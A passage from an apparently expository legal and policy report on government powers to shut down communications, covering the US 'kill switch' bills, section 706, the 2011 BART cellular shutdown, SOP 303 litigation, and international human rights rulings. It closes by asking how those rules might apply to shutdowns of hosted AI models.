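Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would first list the "covered critical infrastructure", meaning systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. The department already took such a catastrophe to mean some combination of more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion in first-year economic damage, mass evacuations lasting over a month, and severe damage to national security. The committee's report shows that the death and damage figures came from this interpretation and were not in the bill. The committee expected the department to keep the interpretation, but a later secretary could presumably have changed it. *Should the Internet have an 'off' switch?* (Swartz, 2011) mistakenly presented the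 figures as conditions in the bill itself.

The president could declare a national cyber emergency if someone was exploiting a weakness in a listed system, or was about to. The president had to tell Congress what the threat was, why existing security was not enough and what measures were necessary, and had to do so before the declaration unless the attack made that impossible. The director of a new cybersecurity centre in the department could then order the owners of listed systems to take emergency measures. These had to be the least disruptive measures that would meet the threat, and owners could use their own methods if the director found them equally effective.

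A declaration lasted 30 days, and the president could extend it 30 days at a time. On 24 June the committee amended the bill to require Congress's approval for any extension beyond 120 days. This limit was much firmer than India's 15-day cap, because Indian officials can renew shutdown orders indefinitely. The amendment also clarified that a declaration did not authorize the government to take over private networks or conduct surveillance. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's account, in which the director would "assume control" of critical infrastructure, is hard to reconcile with the amended bill.

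The weakest safeguard was access to the courts. An owner who thought the department had wrongly listed its system could appeal within the department but had to comply in the meantime. Swartz reports that the bill specifically prohibited courts from reviewing the listing.

### Was it a kill switch?

The sponsors argued that their bill was narrower than the power the president already had. According to eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* (2011), they called the 1934 law a "crude sledgehammer" and said their measures would apply only to the most critical systems. Tom Kellermann, a security executive who supported the bill, compared it to a scalpel. CIO's *US bill would prohibit Internet 'kill switch'* reported that Lieberman said the legislation contained no kill switch and that nobody could turn off the internet in the United States anyway.

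S. 3480's procedure was more careful than section 706's. The president would have had to follow a defined sequence of steps, choose the least disruptive measure and get Congress's agreement to continue emergency measures past a set date. But eWeek pointed out that the bill did not repeal any of section 706. A president who found the new procedure too restrictive could have proclaimed a threat of war and used the old one. The bill would also have extended emergency orders to companies that section 706 does not cover, such as electricity generators.

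Critics also doubted that the bill was as narrow as its sponsors believed. It borrowed its basic definition of critical infrastructure from the USA Patriot Act, which covers any system so vital that losing it would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The ACLU, the American Library Association and others asked for stronger protection of speech and privacy. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, thought more than 50,000 public bodies might have to meet the bill's security standards. The committee replied that far fewer would, because a system counted only if its loss would cause a catastrophe. The number depended on a list that the department had not yet written.

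That made the lack of judicial review more serious. Berin Szoka, of the free-market think tank TechFreedom, argued that no definition, however tight, would prevent abuse unless courts could review how officials applied it. This was probably the critics' best argument, because a statutory limit such as "least disruptive" does little to protect a company if no independent body can enforce it.

The term "kill switch" was partly justified. The bill created no central device and did not say that the president could turn off the internet, but eWeek interpreted it as allowing orders to disconnect critical computers, networks and websites. The CBO also considered it possible, though very unlikely, that an emergency plan would interrupt telephone or electricity service in a large metropolitan area. Cutting a city's phone service would resemble Egypt's blackout, though disconnecting one infected control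 system hardly would. Because the CBO assigned such an interruption a low probability, it estimated the government's resulting liability at $10 million over five years.

The security expert Bruce Schneier opposed the whole idea in *Internet Kill Switch*, arguing that attackers could get around a national cutoff through satellite phones or small foreign providers. He also thought nobody could predict what else would fail, from cash machines to military logistics. A built-in switch would give attackers a new target, and he expected an accident or a hacker to trigger it before any president did. These are strong objections to isolating the country or a city, but they are weaker against ordering one power company to disconnect a compromised system, which is the kind of order the sponsors said they had in mind.

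### After Egypt's blackout

Egypt's shutdown in January 2011 made the sponsors' position much harder to defend. According to Schneier, Lieberman had earlier justified his proposal by pointing out that China could shut off its internet. On 1 February, with Egypt still offline, the three senators called President Hosni Mubarak's actions "totally wrong" in a statement. They said their bill concerned external attacks and promised that its next version would explicitly prohibit a president from doing what Mubarak had done.

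They introduced that version, S. 413, on 17 February under a new name, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. Bloomberg (2011) found it almost identical to the old bill, except that it let owners challenge their listing in federal court and included the ban on shutting down the internet. The ban cited section 706 (U.S. Senate, 2011), so it would have restricted the old power as well as the new one, though McCullagh noted that it left the rest of the existing authority alone.

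If, as the sponsors argued, nobody can turn off the internet in the United States, the bill's ban on doing so may prohibit only something that cannot happen. The ACLU agreed that a complete shutdown was not feasible, but warned that the government could still shut down websites and servers and block much of the public's access. The ban did not clearly cover a regional blackout or an order to a single provider. The new right to go to court was also limited, since it concerned the listing and created no express way to challenge an emergency order. Within a week, Moscaritolo (2011) reported in *Updated cybersecurity bill draws continued criticism* that critics remained opposed.

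The full Senate never voted on either bill. S. 3480 was still on the Senate's calendar when that Congress ended. LegiScan's *US SB413* (2011) shows that S. 413 died after a committee hearing in May 2011. Fear of a kill switch clearly damaged the bills, and Bloomberg reported that it had turned some businesses and consumer groups against the proposal after Egypt's internet shutdown. It was probably not the only reason they failed, because at least seven cybersecurity bills were competing in that Congress and S. 413 also contained security requirements for private companies. In February 2012 Lieberman, Collins, Rockefeller and Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced another bill, which gave the president no express emergency power, but it did not become law either.

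### The power that remained

Opderbeck calls the removal of the kill switch from the 2012 bill "something of a ruse", because many policymakers assumed that section 706 already gave the president sweeping power over the internet. Opponents had stopped a power with a 120-day limit and a duty to minimise disruption, but the president kept a radio power with no fixed end date and a wire power that can last until six months after a war. Passing S. 3480 would not have changed this, because it left section 706 intact. The loss of S. 413's ban mattered more because the ban, though weak, would have put at least one new limit on the old law. Members of Congress face a similar problem with the 2026 AI bills, because the June order against Anthropic relied on existing export-control powers that would remain even if Congress rejected a new shutdown law.

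On 22 September 2020, Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters introduced the *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* to amend section 706. The bill would have removed the president's powers to close or take over radio and wire facilities, but kept the wartime power to give essential messages priority. Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie led the bill in the House, according to MeriTalk's *New Legislation Would Stop White House From Unplugging Telecom*. The Senate bill did not advance beyond committee.

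Representative Anna Eshoo's Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act would have kept the president's power to close networks but restricted it. The bill would have allowed a shutdown only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. The president would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. The order would normally have lapsed 48 hours after that notice unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party. The government would have had to compensate both providers and their customers. These limits go well beyond those in S. 3480, and a president would struggle to keep a politically motivated shutdown going under them. But a real emergency might make it hard for Congress to vote within two days, especially with communications down. The bill partly allowed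 for this by letting congressional leaders extend the deadline.

Section 706 was still in force in April 2026 and had not changed in substance since 1951. Joyce worries less about an actual blackout than about the leverage the section gives a president. A president who disliked certain news coverage could warn mobile companies to stop carrying it or risk having their networks shut down. The companies might comply without any proclamation, leaving no order for a court to review.

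## The 2011 BART cellular shutdown and the secret federal wireless protocol

US officials have cut off mobile phones without using section 706 or involving the president. On 11 August 2011 the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), which runs trains around San Francisco, switched off mobile service in four of its stations to prevent a protest. In an ACLU post, *No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART*, Ozer (2011) called BART the first known US government agency to block phone service to disrupt a political protest. The federal government had had its own procedure for shutting down mobile networks, across a whole city if necessary, since 2006, but had not published the text.

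### Three hours without phones

On 3 July 2011 a BART police officer shot and killed Charles Hill, a 45-year-old homeless man, at Civic Center station. Police said he had lunged at officers with a knife. On 11 July protesters gathered at the station during the evening rush. One climbed on top of a train and others held doors open. BART later told customers in a letter that this disrupted 96 trains, about two-thirds of those running.

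In August BART police learned of a second protest, planned for the 11th. According to the letter, the organisers meant to send colour-coded teams to several platforms, phone them instructions once they arrived, and have people report police positions by text. Linton Johnson, the agency's chief spokesman, told the Associated Press (2011) that BART police asked employees for ideas, "good or bad, constitutional or unconstitutional". Johnson thought of cutting the power to BART's wireless equipment while lying awake early on the 11th. He emailed the police, the deputy police chief liked the idea, and Sherwood Wakeman, the interim general manager and previously the agency's top lawyer, approved it.

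BART decided quickly. flyingpenguin's *BART Wireless Ban Email Exposes "Not a Whole Lot of Thought"* quotes emails, obtained by the Bay Citizen, in which the deputy chief asked whether anyone could "think of a downside". Senior staff discussed the plan for 15 to 30 minutes, and Wakeman signed off by 8:45 a.m. BART's elected board heard about it that afternoon, less than three hours before the protest was due. Police chief Kenton Rainey later said that he had ordered the blackout, according to METRO Magazine's *BART wireless policy will limit shutdowns* (2011). Both accounts could be true, but BART had no written policy on whose decision it was.

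BART controlled the equipment that carried the phone companies' signals underground, so it could cut service without their help. It first said it had asked the companies to cut service, but corrected itself within hours, according to Computerwoche's *Bay Area transit police cut mobile service to thwart protest*. It had only notified them shortly beforehand. Federal law bans jamming a phone signal (Route Fifty, 2011), so it mattered legally that BART had instead switched off a signal it was helping to provide.

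The cut began at 4 p.m. and could have lasted four hours, but BART restored service at 7 p.m. Cell phones stopped working on the platforms and in parts of the concourses above them, though not at street level. BART sent more than 120 extra police officers and staff with radios, and passengers could still use courtesy phones on the platforms and intercoms on the trains. The agency received no reports of passenger emergencies during the cut.

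The protest never took place. "It stopped the protest," the board's president, Bob Franklin, said of the shutdown. East Bay Express' *BART Proves Cellphone Shutdown Was a Mistake*, an opinion column, suggested that the intelligence might have been wrong. Nobody can tell which is right, but BART soon showed that it had another option. When about 50 people demonstrated against the shutdown the following Monday, BART left the phones on and briefly closed four stations. It handled a protest a week later in much the same way. Closing stations kept crowds away from the tracks without silencing anyone, though it inconvenienced passengers, which was part of what BART had wanted to avoid.

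### Free speech against platform safety

BART argued that its decision had nothing to do with free speech. It let people demonstrate outside the ticket gates if they had a permit, but not on platforms, where a crowd could push someone onto an electrified rail. Trains stopped in tunnels could also delay medical help. These fears were reasonable after the disruption of 11 July.

But a ban on demonstrating on platforms doesn't justify stopping passengers from using their phones there. Aaron Caplan, a law professor, said in the Associated Press' *Questions surround San Francisco cell phone shutdown* that officials can arrest people for crimes they commit but can't shut down phones because someone might commit a crime later. Len Niehoff, another law professor, objected that the shutdown blocked peaceful and lawful conversations along with any unlawful ones. Gene Policinski of the First Amendment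 Center was more sympathetic, and thought a court might accept a restriction limited to a specific place and time if the threat was immediate. BART's shutdown was narrow in that sense, at least compared with the blackouts of whole districts in India.

Opponents also disputed the safety argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that working phones make passengers safer, and noted that BART had decided shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to bring mobile service to its platforms and trains. One passenger worried that he could not have called 911. The courtesy phones and extra staff reduced that danger but didn't remove it, since a passenger would first have to reach a phone or a staff member.

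Neither the ACLU nor the EFF sued that August, although civil liberties advocates feared that other agencies would copy the tactic if nobody challenged it in court. The debate moved to the FCC, which opened an investigation. Its chairman, Julius Genachowski, promised guidance that would set a "high bar" for service interruptions, according to Next TV's *FCC to Provide Guidance on Cell Phone Service Interruptions*.

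In March 2012 the FCC issued a notice that asked for public comments on wireless shutdowns but set no rule. Next TV's *FCC Seeks Comment on Intentional Wireless Service Interruptions* reports that the FCC asked a couple of dozen questions and expressed concern that such shutdowns had received too little analysis. Eight groups replied jointly in CDT's *Wireless Shutdown Comments* that shutdowns threaten public safety whether governments order them or companies choose them. BART's new general manager, Grace Crunican, defended a temporary cut as "a necessary tool" when harm is imminent, according to PRIVACY Forum's *BART Defends Mobile Service Shutdown* (2012).

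### BART's policy and California's court-order law

Meanwhile, on 1 December 2011, BART's board had adopted a policy that allows an interruption only in "extraordinary circumstances", when there is strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity that threatens people's safety, according to BART's *Extraordinary circumstances only for cell phone interruptions* (2011). BART must promptly notify emergency services and the board of any interruption. An earlier draft had left the decision to the general manager, but the final version required an operating procedure that the general manager would approve. CBS News' *BART Adopts New Cell Phone Policy In Wake Of Shutdown Flap* reports that, at the FCC's suggestion, the board added a requirement that the safety benefits of a cut outweigh its safety risks.

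The policy might still have allowed the shutdown of 11 August. Its examples of extraordinary circumstances include phone-triggered explosives, violent crime, and specific plans to "substantially disrupt public transit services". BART believed it had evidence of such a plan. Bryce Nesbitt, the only member of the public to comment at the meeting, asked the board to delete the transit example because it could apply to many protests, but the board refused. EFF had wanted BART to acknowledge that the August shutdown would break the new policy, and to give up any claim that it could cut service without a court hearing.

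California's legislature later imposed a requirement close to the one EFF wanted. The original statute, reproduced by Public.Law, required a judicial officer's signed order before government bodies, or phone companies acting at their request, could interrupt service to protect public safety or prevent a crime. The California Legislature's *Government interruption of communications* (2017) moved the rules into the Penal Code. Anyone who loses service can petition a court to restore it, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*.

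The law has an exception for emergencies in which officials cannot wait for a judge. According to FindLaw, a company that complies with a court order has a complete legal defence, as does one that complies with only a "statement of intent" or an instruction from officials. The company therefore doesn't have to decide whether the emergency is real, but it also has little reason to question a doubtful claim. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 11481* lists other interruptions the law does not cover, such as blocking prisoners' unauthorised phones or sending an emergency alert.

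If this law had been in force in 2011, BART would have struggled to use the emergency exception. Its police had detailed intelligence on 10 August, and Wakeman approved the cut more than seven hours before it began, which was probably enough time to find a judge. Even a quick hearing would have required someone to answer the deputy chief's question about the downside.

### How Standard Operating Procedure 303 works

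The federal procedure grew out of an earlier shutdown in New York. After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels (the Lincoln, Holland, Queens and Brooklyn Battery) because they feared similar attacks there. They warned neither the phone companies nor the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a summary by a committee that advises the president on telecommunications, says this caused disorder. Fordham IPLJ's *The FOIA Fight for SOP 303* (2015) reports that the tunnels went without service for almost two weeks.

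The committee set up a working group that August, and on 9 March 2006 a federal communications body approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). Its best-known purpose is to stop someone from detonating a bomb by phone. The procedure can apply to a single tunnel or bridge or to "an entire metropolitan area", according to a Department of Homeland Security statement quoted by the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2013).

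A state's homeland security adviser or certain officials in the department can request a shutdown from the department's National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications. The centre verifies the request and asks a fixed series of questions to determine whether a shutdown is necessary. If it approves, it passes the decision to the mobile companies that serve the area. It also coordinates the return of service, which nobody was clearly responsible for in 2005.

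Routing requests through one office helps a phone company confirm that an urgent caller is a real official and avoid conflicting orders from several agencies. But the procedure includes no court. Bankston (2012), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that no judge reviews a shutdown before or after it happens, and that customers get no notice or chance to challenge it. In California, a state official who wanted to use SOP 303 would presumably also have to satisfy the state's court-order law.

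Benton's *Court won't force US to divulge secret strategy* quotes an appeals court's description of SOP 303 as a "unified voluntary process". SOP 303 therefore seems to organise companies' cooperation rather than compel it. If a company refused, officials would need some other legal power. In practice, a company would be very unlikely to refuse after a verified bomb warning.

### The lawsuit over the text

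In July 2012, prompted by the BART shutdown, EPIC filed a freedom of information request for SOP 303, its list of questions, and any instructions for carrying it out. The Department of Homeland Security replied in August that it could find no such records. EPIC appealed and then sued in February 2013. The office that handled the appeal sent the request back for another search, and the department found SOP 303, which included the questions and instructions. It released the document in June 2013 with most of the text blacked out.

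The department relied on two exemptions in the freedom of information law. One protects techniques for law enforcement "investigations or prosecutions", and the other protects law enforcement records whose release could endanger the life or safety of "any individual". In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, the district court (Boasberg, 2013) rejected both arguments. Congress had changed the law in 1986 so that the exemptions as a group could cover records about preventing crime, but it kept the narrower words "investigations or prosecutions" in the first exemption, and these do not cover preventing an explosion. The department responded that an unexploded bomb preserves evidence, an argument the judge dismissed as "too little, too late".

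On the second exemption, the department argued that publication would help bombers defeat the procedure and so endanger anyone near a bomb. Boasberg replied that this could mean anyone in the United States, and that the department had to identify the people at risk more specifically. Another court had let the government withhold maps of the areas that would flood if certain dams failed, but Boasberg noted that the people at risk in that case lived in known places. He said he was not deciding whether publication would be wise, and he suspended his order to give the government time to classify the document or ask Congress for a new exemption if it thought release too dangerous.

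The department appealed instead and won in February 2015. The appeals court held that "any individual" does not require officials to know in advance who would be in danger. According to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the court reasoned that the emergency itself sets a limit, even if nobody can say beforehand who will be near the bomb. That reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better than Boasberg's. But it makes the exemption very broad, since officials can describe almost any security plan as protecting some unknown person. EPIC made this argument to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in January 2016.

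The appeals court had left open whether parts of the document could safely be made public. In July 2015 the department released some passages it had previously withheld, according to EPIC's history of the case. Boasberg then ruled that it did not have to release any more. A year later he nevertheless ordered the department to pay $20,145 towards EPIC's legal costs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*.

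### What the secrecy protected

The department's most convincing fear was that someone who knew how the centre verified callers might impersonate an authorised official and shut down a city's phones, or switch them back on while a bomb was still in place. That is a good reason to hide verification methods, names and direct phone numbers. EPIC did not contest the removal of officials' names and contact details.

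The department also feared that bombers would work around the procedure. This is a weaker reason to withhold most of the document, because the government had already disclosed that it could shut down networks to stop phone-triggered bombs, and a bomber who knew that could already choose another trigger. Whether to withhold the exact questions is harder to decide, because they might help someone stage a false emergency but would also best show whether officials could use the procedure against a protest.

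Homeland Security told the Bay Citizen in 2011 that it would never advise a transit agency to cut service merely because of a protest, according to East Bay Express. The public could not check whether SOP 303 contained that limit without the full text. It also could not fully check whether officials had to weigh the loss of emergency calls, how long a shutdown could last, or when the centre had to refuse a request. EPIC argued in its original request that informed debate about shutdown procedures was impossible without this information.

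BART and California had published their conditions for a shutdown without disclosing any passwords. The department could likewise have released its standards and time limits, if there were any, and withheld the verification steps. A court can order an agency to make that kind of partial release only if the law requires it, and the 2015 ruling gave agencies broad discretion to refuse. The wording of disclosure exemptions in AI bills could similarly affect whether agencies have to release their standards for an AI shutdown.

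There is no publicly confirmed use of SOP 303. The New York tunnel shutdowns came before it existed. The Clearinghouse says BART "supposedly" used it, but BART's accounts describe a local decision about its own equipment, with no request to the federal centre. Reports that officials used it after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing were false, according to Vice's *Homeland Security must disclose when it can shut down cell phone networks*. A citywide shutdown would be hard to hide, so SOP 303 probably hasn't been used on that scale, but a brief shutdown in one tunnel would be much easier to mistake for a fault.

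## International law on stopping telecommunications

Two bodies of international law apply to shutdowns. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telephone, radio and data networks, lets governments cut off private communications and suspend whole services. Human rights treaties, however, allow this only under strict conditions.

### What the telecommunications treaty permits

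Article 33 of the ITU constitution recognises the public's right to use the international telecommunications service. Article 34 allows a state to stop any private telegram that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must immediately notify the office that sent the telegram, unless the notice would endanger security. The state may also cut off "any other private telecommunications" on the same grounds, which today means nearly everything people send. Article 34 does not require notice for these.

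Article 35 is broader. It lets a state suspend international service entirely, or only for certain destinations or kinds of message, without giving a reason. But the state must immediately notify every other member state through the ITU's Secretary-General. It is unclear how often governments do this, but they probably don't do it regularly, since they often don't admit to shutdowns even at home. The article also covers only international service, so a government that cut mobile data in one province could argue that it had nothing to report.

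Users have no remedy under the ITU constitution. In Article 36, the member states accept no responsibility towards them, "particularly as regards claims for damages". Only states can bring disputes about the treaty, through negotiation, arbitration or similar means, and few would want to challenge a power they reserve for themselves. But these articles don't release a state from its other treaties, so a government can comply with the constitution and still violate human rights law.

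### The three-part test

The main global treaty on free expression is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined. Its Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes three tests:

- The law must provide for it.
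- It must serve a legitimate aim: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
- It must be necessary for that aim, which courts and UN bodies interpret as also requiring it to be proportionate.

Suppose a government orders operators to cut mobile data nationwide for the week before an election because it fears that rumours will set off violence. In May 2025 the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) applied the full test to a similar measure. Senegal had suspended mobile internet in June 2023, when the conviction of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko led to demonstrations, and again in July, when he was under arrest. Olatayo's *A Review of L’Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l’Information* describes the court's reasoning, which suggests how a court would rule on the election order.

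The government would first have to cite a law. Senegal cited its Electronic Communications Code and other texts that gave officials broad emergency powers over networks. The court found these too general, because a law that permits a shutdown must set out the conditions, scope, safeguards and oversight. The ITU constitution would not provide the missing legal authority, since Article 34 refers back to national law.

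Preventing election violence is a legitimate aim, but officials would also claim it if their real aim were to silence the opposition, which is not legitimate. The court therefore asked for evidence. It found Senegal's general references to "hateful and subversive messages" insufficient without examples or an analysis of the risk. The government in the example would need to show which messages it feared, where they were circulating and why it expected violence to follow.

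The order would most likely fail on necessity and proportionality. Officials could have specific posts removed, block accounts, prosecute people who incite violence, or cut service only where violence had broken out. If they could not explain why these steps would fail, the national cut would go further than necessary. The cut would also silence millions of people who had spread no rumours, in the week when voters most need information about the candidates. Senegal argued that its cuts were short and that fixed lines still worked, but it lost. A cut of a few hours in one town during an attack, with emergency calls still working, would be much more likely to pass.

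Article 21 of the Covenant separately protects peaceful assembly, and a week without mobile data would make rallies harder to organise. But claimants have to show that a shutdown had this effect. In the Senegal case they cited the right without explaining how the shutdown had hindered any gathering, and the court rejected that part of the claim.

A government could also try to derogate from (temporarily suspend) some of its obligations. Article 4 allows this for free expression and assembly, but only in an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". A tense election would rarely qualify. The government must officially proclaim the emergency, inform the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, and do no more than the situation strictly requires. It would therefore have to justify the length and scope of any shutdown.

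### UN resolutions and the 2022 report

In resolution 32/13 of 2016, the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, condemned measures that intentionally prevent or disrupt access to information online "in violation of international human rights law" and called on states to stop them. Because the condemnation covers only measures that violate that law, a government could support the resolution and still insist that its own shutdowns were lawful. The Council adopted resolution 44/20, on peaceful protests, in 2020. In resolution 47/16 of 2021, it asked the UN human rights office to study shutdowns.

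Council resolutions do not bind states, but lawyers can cite them as evidence of how governments interpret the Covenant, which binds its parties. An expert's report to the UN Human Rights Council (2021) examined shutdowns as a means of suppressing peaceful assembly. It aimed to propose a way of ending them, a more ambitious goal than that of resolution 32/13.

In 2022, the UN human rights office, OHCHR, published the study that the Council had requested. It found that shutdowns rarely meet the standards of legality, necessity and proportionality, according to UN Geneva. Kreitem, writing for the Internet Society, reports that the office called on states not to disrupt access by any method, including throttling. OHCHR also recommended that a court authorise any shutdown, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Says Any Internet Shutdown Should be*.

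These two recommendations are in tension, since a court would have no shutdowns to authorise if states stopped imposing them. The office probably meant the second as a minimum for governments that ignore the first. California's law comes close to that minimum, but India's review committees, which are made up of officials, and the US government's SOP 303 do not.

### The West African court's rulings

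The ECOWAS court had decided its earlier shutdown cases without ruling on whether the shutdowns were proportionate. In September 2017 Togo cut internet access during protests calling for presidential term limits. Seven organisations and a journalist sued. They said the operators, Togocel and Moov, had orders to keep diplomatic and government services running while cutting off everyone else. Togo did not deny the shutdown, but said that hate speech was spreading and that it feared civil war.

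In *Amnesty International Togo v The Togolese Republic* (2020), the ECOWAS Court held that internet access, though not strictly a fundamental right, is a "derivative right" that states must protect because people use the internet to exercise their freedom of expression. The court accepted that a threat to national security can justify restrictions, but it found Togo's shutdown unlawful because Togo had not shown any law that authorised it. It awarded each applicant 2 million CFA francs (about €3,000) and ordered Togo to prevent a repetition and pass laws protecting free expression.

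Under that reasoning, a government could defend a shutdown by first passing a law that allowed it. The applicants had anticipated this and asked the court to condemn a draft law that they said would let Togo's government cut the internet whenever it wished, but the judges refused. The 2025 Senegal ruling makes this defense much harder, because the law must now be specific and the shutdown must still be necessary.

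Nigeria banned Twitter on 4 June 2021, two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court finds Nigeria violated freedom of expression with Twitter blocking* reports that the government also threatened to prosecute anyone who kept using it. The ECOWAS Court issued an interim order against such prosecutions the same month, according to JURIST's *ECOWAS court orders Nigeria to stop prosecuting Twitter users* (2021). It ruled on the ban itself in July 2022, after Nigeria had lifted it (Access Now, 2022).

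Nigeria, like Togo, could not cite a law or court order authorising the ban. The court found the ban unlawful and told Nigeria not to repeat it and to reform its laws. However, according to the extracts Chima published in *SERAP & Ors. v Federal Republic of Nigeria (2022)*, it dismissed a claim for 500 million naira because the applicants had not proved any loss. Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea* reports that the court also ruled against Guinea, which did not defend the case, over its shutdowns around a referendum and an election in 2020.

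Togo does not seem to have complied with the judgment for long. *Togo blocked Facebook, Telegram, Signal, YouTube, and DuckDuckGo amid protests* (Xynou and Yachmeneva, 2025) reports, based on censorship measurements, that at least three networks began blocking Facebook, Telegram and Signal when new protests broke out on 26 June 2025, five years and a day after the judgment. The government had not explained the disruptions when Media Foundation for West Africa's *Togo internet disruptions amid post protest repression* accused it of flouting the ruling. Access Now's *Togolese authorities must uphold human rights online and off during protests* also lists blocks during the 2020 presidential election, but that vote took place four months before the judgment.

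### The European court's blocking cases

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 contains a very similar test. Its main internet cases concern blocked websites and platforms, not national blackouts. The table below draws on the Court's *Access to Internet and freedom to receive and impart information and ideas* (2024), the European Audiovisual Observatory for the Azerbaijan case, and Doughty Street Chambers' *Russia’s measures to restrict access to social media platforms violate Article 10* for the 2026 judgment.

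| Case | What the state restricted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey (2012) | All of Google Sites, because of one site | Violation: the Turkish court had not considered a narrower block |
| Akdeniz v. Turkey (2014) | Two music sites, over copyright | Inadmissible: the user had many other ways to hear music |
| Cengiz v. Turkey (2015) | All of YouTube | Violation: the law did not allow a blanket block |
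| Kharitonov v. Russia and three related cases (2020) | Whole sites, including some that merely shared an address with the target | Violation: arbitrary effects and poor safeguards |
| Wikimedia v. Turkey (2022) | All of Wikipedia | Inadmissible: Turkey's Constitutional Court had already given redress |
| RFE/RL v. Azerbaijan (2024) | Whole news sites | Violation: the law did not properly provide for the blocks |
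| Twitter and Meta v. Russia (2026) | Content on social media platforms | Violation |

The European Court of Human Rights has mostly objected to states blocking far more than they needed to. In the YouTube case, a Turkish court had blocked the entire site because of ten pages, then rejected the users' appeal because they were not parties to the investigation, according to inimoigustegiid.ee's *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey*. The users won their case against Turkey but received no compensation for non-financial harm because the judges considered the finding of a violation sufficient (European Court of Human Rights, *Case of Cengiz and Others v. Turkey*, 2015).

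Turkey responded by lifting the blocks on Google Sites and YouTube and amending Article 8 of its internet law in 2019 and 2020. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the court's judgments, found that the amendments appeared to close the legal gap. But it kept the cases open and asked for figures on whole-site blocking, according to the Council of Europe's *Ahmet Yıldırım / Türkiye grubu* (2023).

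Turkey has continued to block websites, and by the end of 2025 it had blocked about 1.5 million websites and domain names, according to the Freedom of Expression Association's *Conclusion and General Assessment*. That figure is a poor measure of political censorship, since gambling sites accounted for more than half of the blocks added in 2025. Better evidence comes from March 2025, when the authorities throttled nine platforms across Istanbul for about 42 hours after police detained the city's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. Judges then blocked 985 accounts on X within days.

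Turkey had improved the rule that the European Court of Human Rights criticised, but for the account blocks the judges relied on Article 8/A, a separate national security provision that served much the same purpose. The association's founders brought two challenges connected with Article 8/A, and both have been pending before the European Court for more than six years.

Russia stopped being a party to the Convention in September 2022. The court could still judge Russia's earlier conduct, but its January 2026 ruling for Twitter and Meta was unlikely to change what Russia did.

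### Why enforcement is weak

Regional courts depend on the governments they rule against to enforce their judgments. ECOWAS Court judgments are binding, but a national authority in each state must verify and execute them under domestic procedure. By June 2025, 10 of the 12 member states had designated such an authority, according to the court's *Compliance with the Court's decisions*. The court's chief registrar blamed poor compliance on a lack of political commitment and missing national legislation.

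Ricardo Gonçalves, president of the ECOWAS Court, said in February 2026 that 80% of its judgments could not be enforced (Nnochiri, 2026, *Nigeria, others ignore our judgment, ECOWAS Court laments*). He also said that of the 128 cases filed against Nigeria since 2001, the authorities had executed judgments in 10, another 52 were awaiting execution, and 66 were closed (The Guardian Nigeria, *ECOWAS Court, stakeholders meet over unenforced judgments*). These figures cover cases on every subject, so they don't show whether shutdown rulings are enforced more or less often than others.

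Delay also weakens the rulings. The Togo judgment came almost three years after the shutdown, and the Senegal judgment almost two. A government that wants to get through an election week loses little if a court rules against it years later, especially when the damages are small. Olatayo doubts that such awards deter anyone and sees more value in the declarations and orders for legal reform, which campaigners can use to press for change. Sudan's blackout in 2021 ended sooner because a local judge could order the arrest of telecoms executives, and no regional court has comparable power over the operators.

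The Covenant has no court of its own. A UN committee can hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted the procedure, and its findings do not have the force of a judgment.

### How far the rules reach AI services

These treaties protect communication and access to information, and none of them mentions AI. It is unsettled whether they protect access to a hosted model, one that runs on machines the developer controls. The ITU rules seem to fit worst because they concern the transmission of messages. If a government orders a developer to stop inference, the network can still carry a user's question, but the model no longer answers it. Articles 34 and 35 would apply more naturally if the government ordered operators to block traffic to the model.

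Article 19 of the Covenant fits AI shutdowns better. Someone who asks a model a question is seeking information, which the article protects in any medium. A developer might also have a claim, since the ECOWAS court accepts that companies can have freedom of expression, and Twitter and Meta won their cases in Strasbourg. But those platforms carried messages between people, while a model generates its own answers, so a court could decide that stopping a model is closer to withdrawing a product from sale than to silencing a speaker. Users may have a stronger argument than developers, because the right to receive information doesn't clearly depend on a human speaker.

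Whether people could use other models would probably matter too. The Strasbourg court declined to hear the music listener's case because he had lost only one of many sources, but it heard the YouTube users' case partly because YouTube offered information of particular political and social interest. Someone who loses one chatbot but can switch to several similar ones looks more like the music listener. A user's claim would be stronger if a government stopped every capable model at once, or the only one that could do a particular job.

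In the Senegal ruling, the court found that the shutdown had violated an IT consultant's right to work because he showed that he had lost work without a connection. A programmer who depends on a particular AI model could try to make a similar claim, although losing one tool is a smaller interference than losing the internet.

Even if human rights law protects access to a model, a government could still order a shutdown if it met the three-part test. Stopping a model from attacking other people's computers would clearly be a legitimate aim. It would be harder to show that a specific law authorised the order and that a narrower restriction would not have worked.

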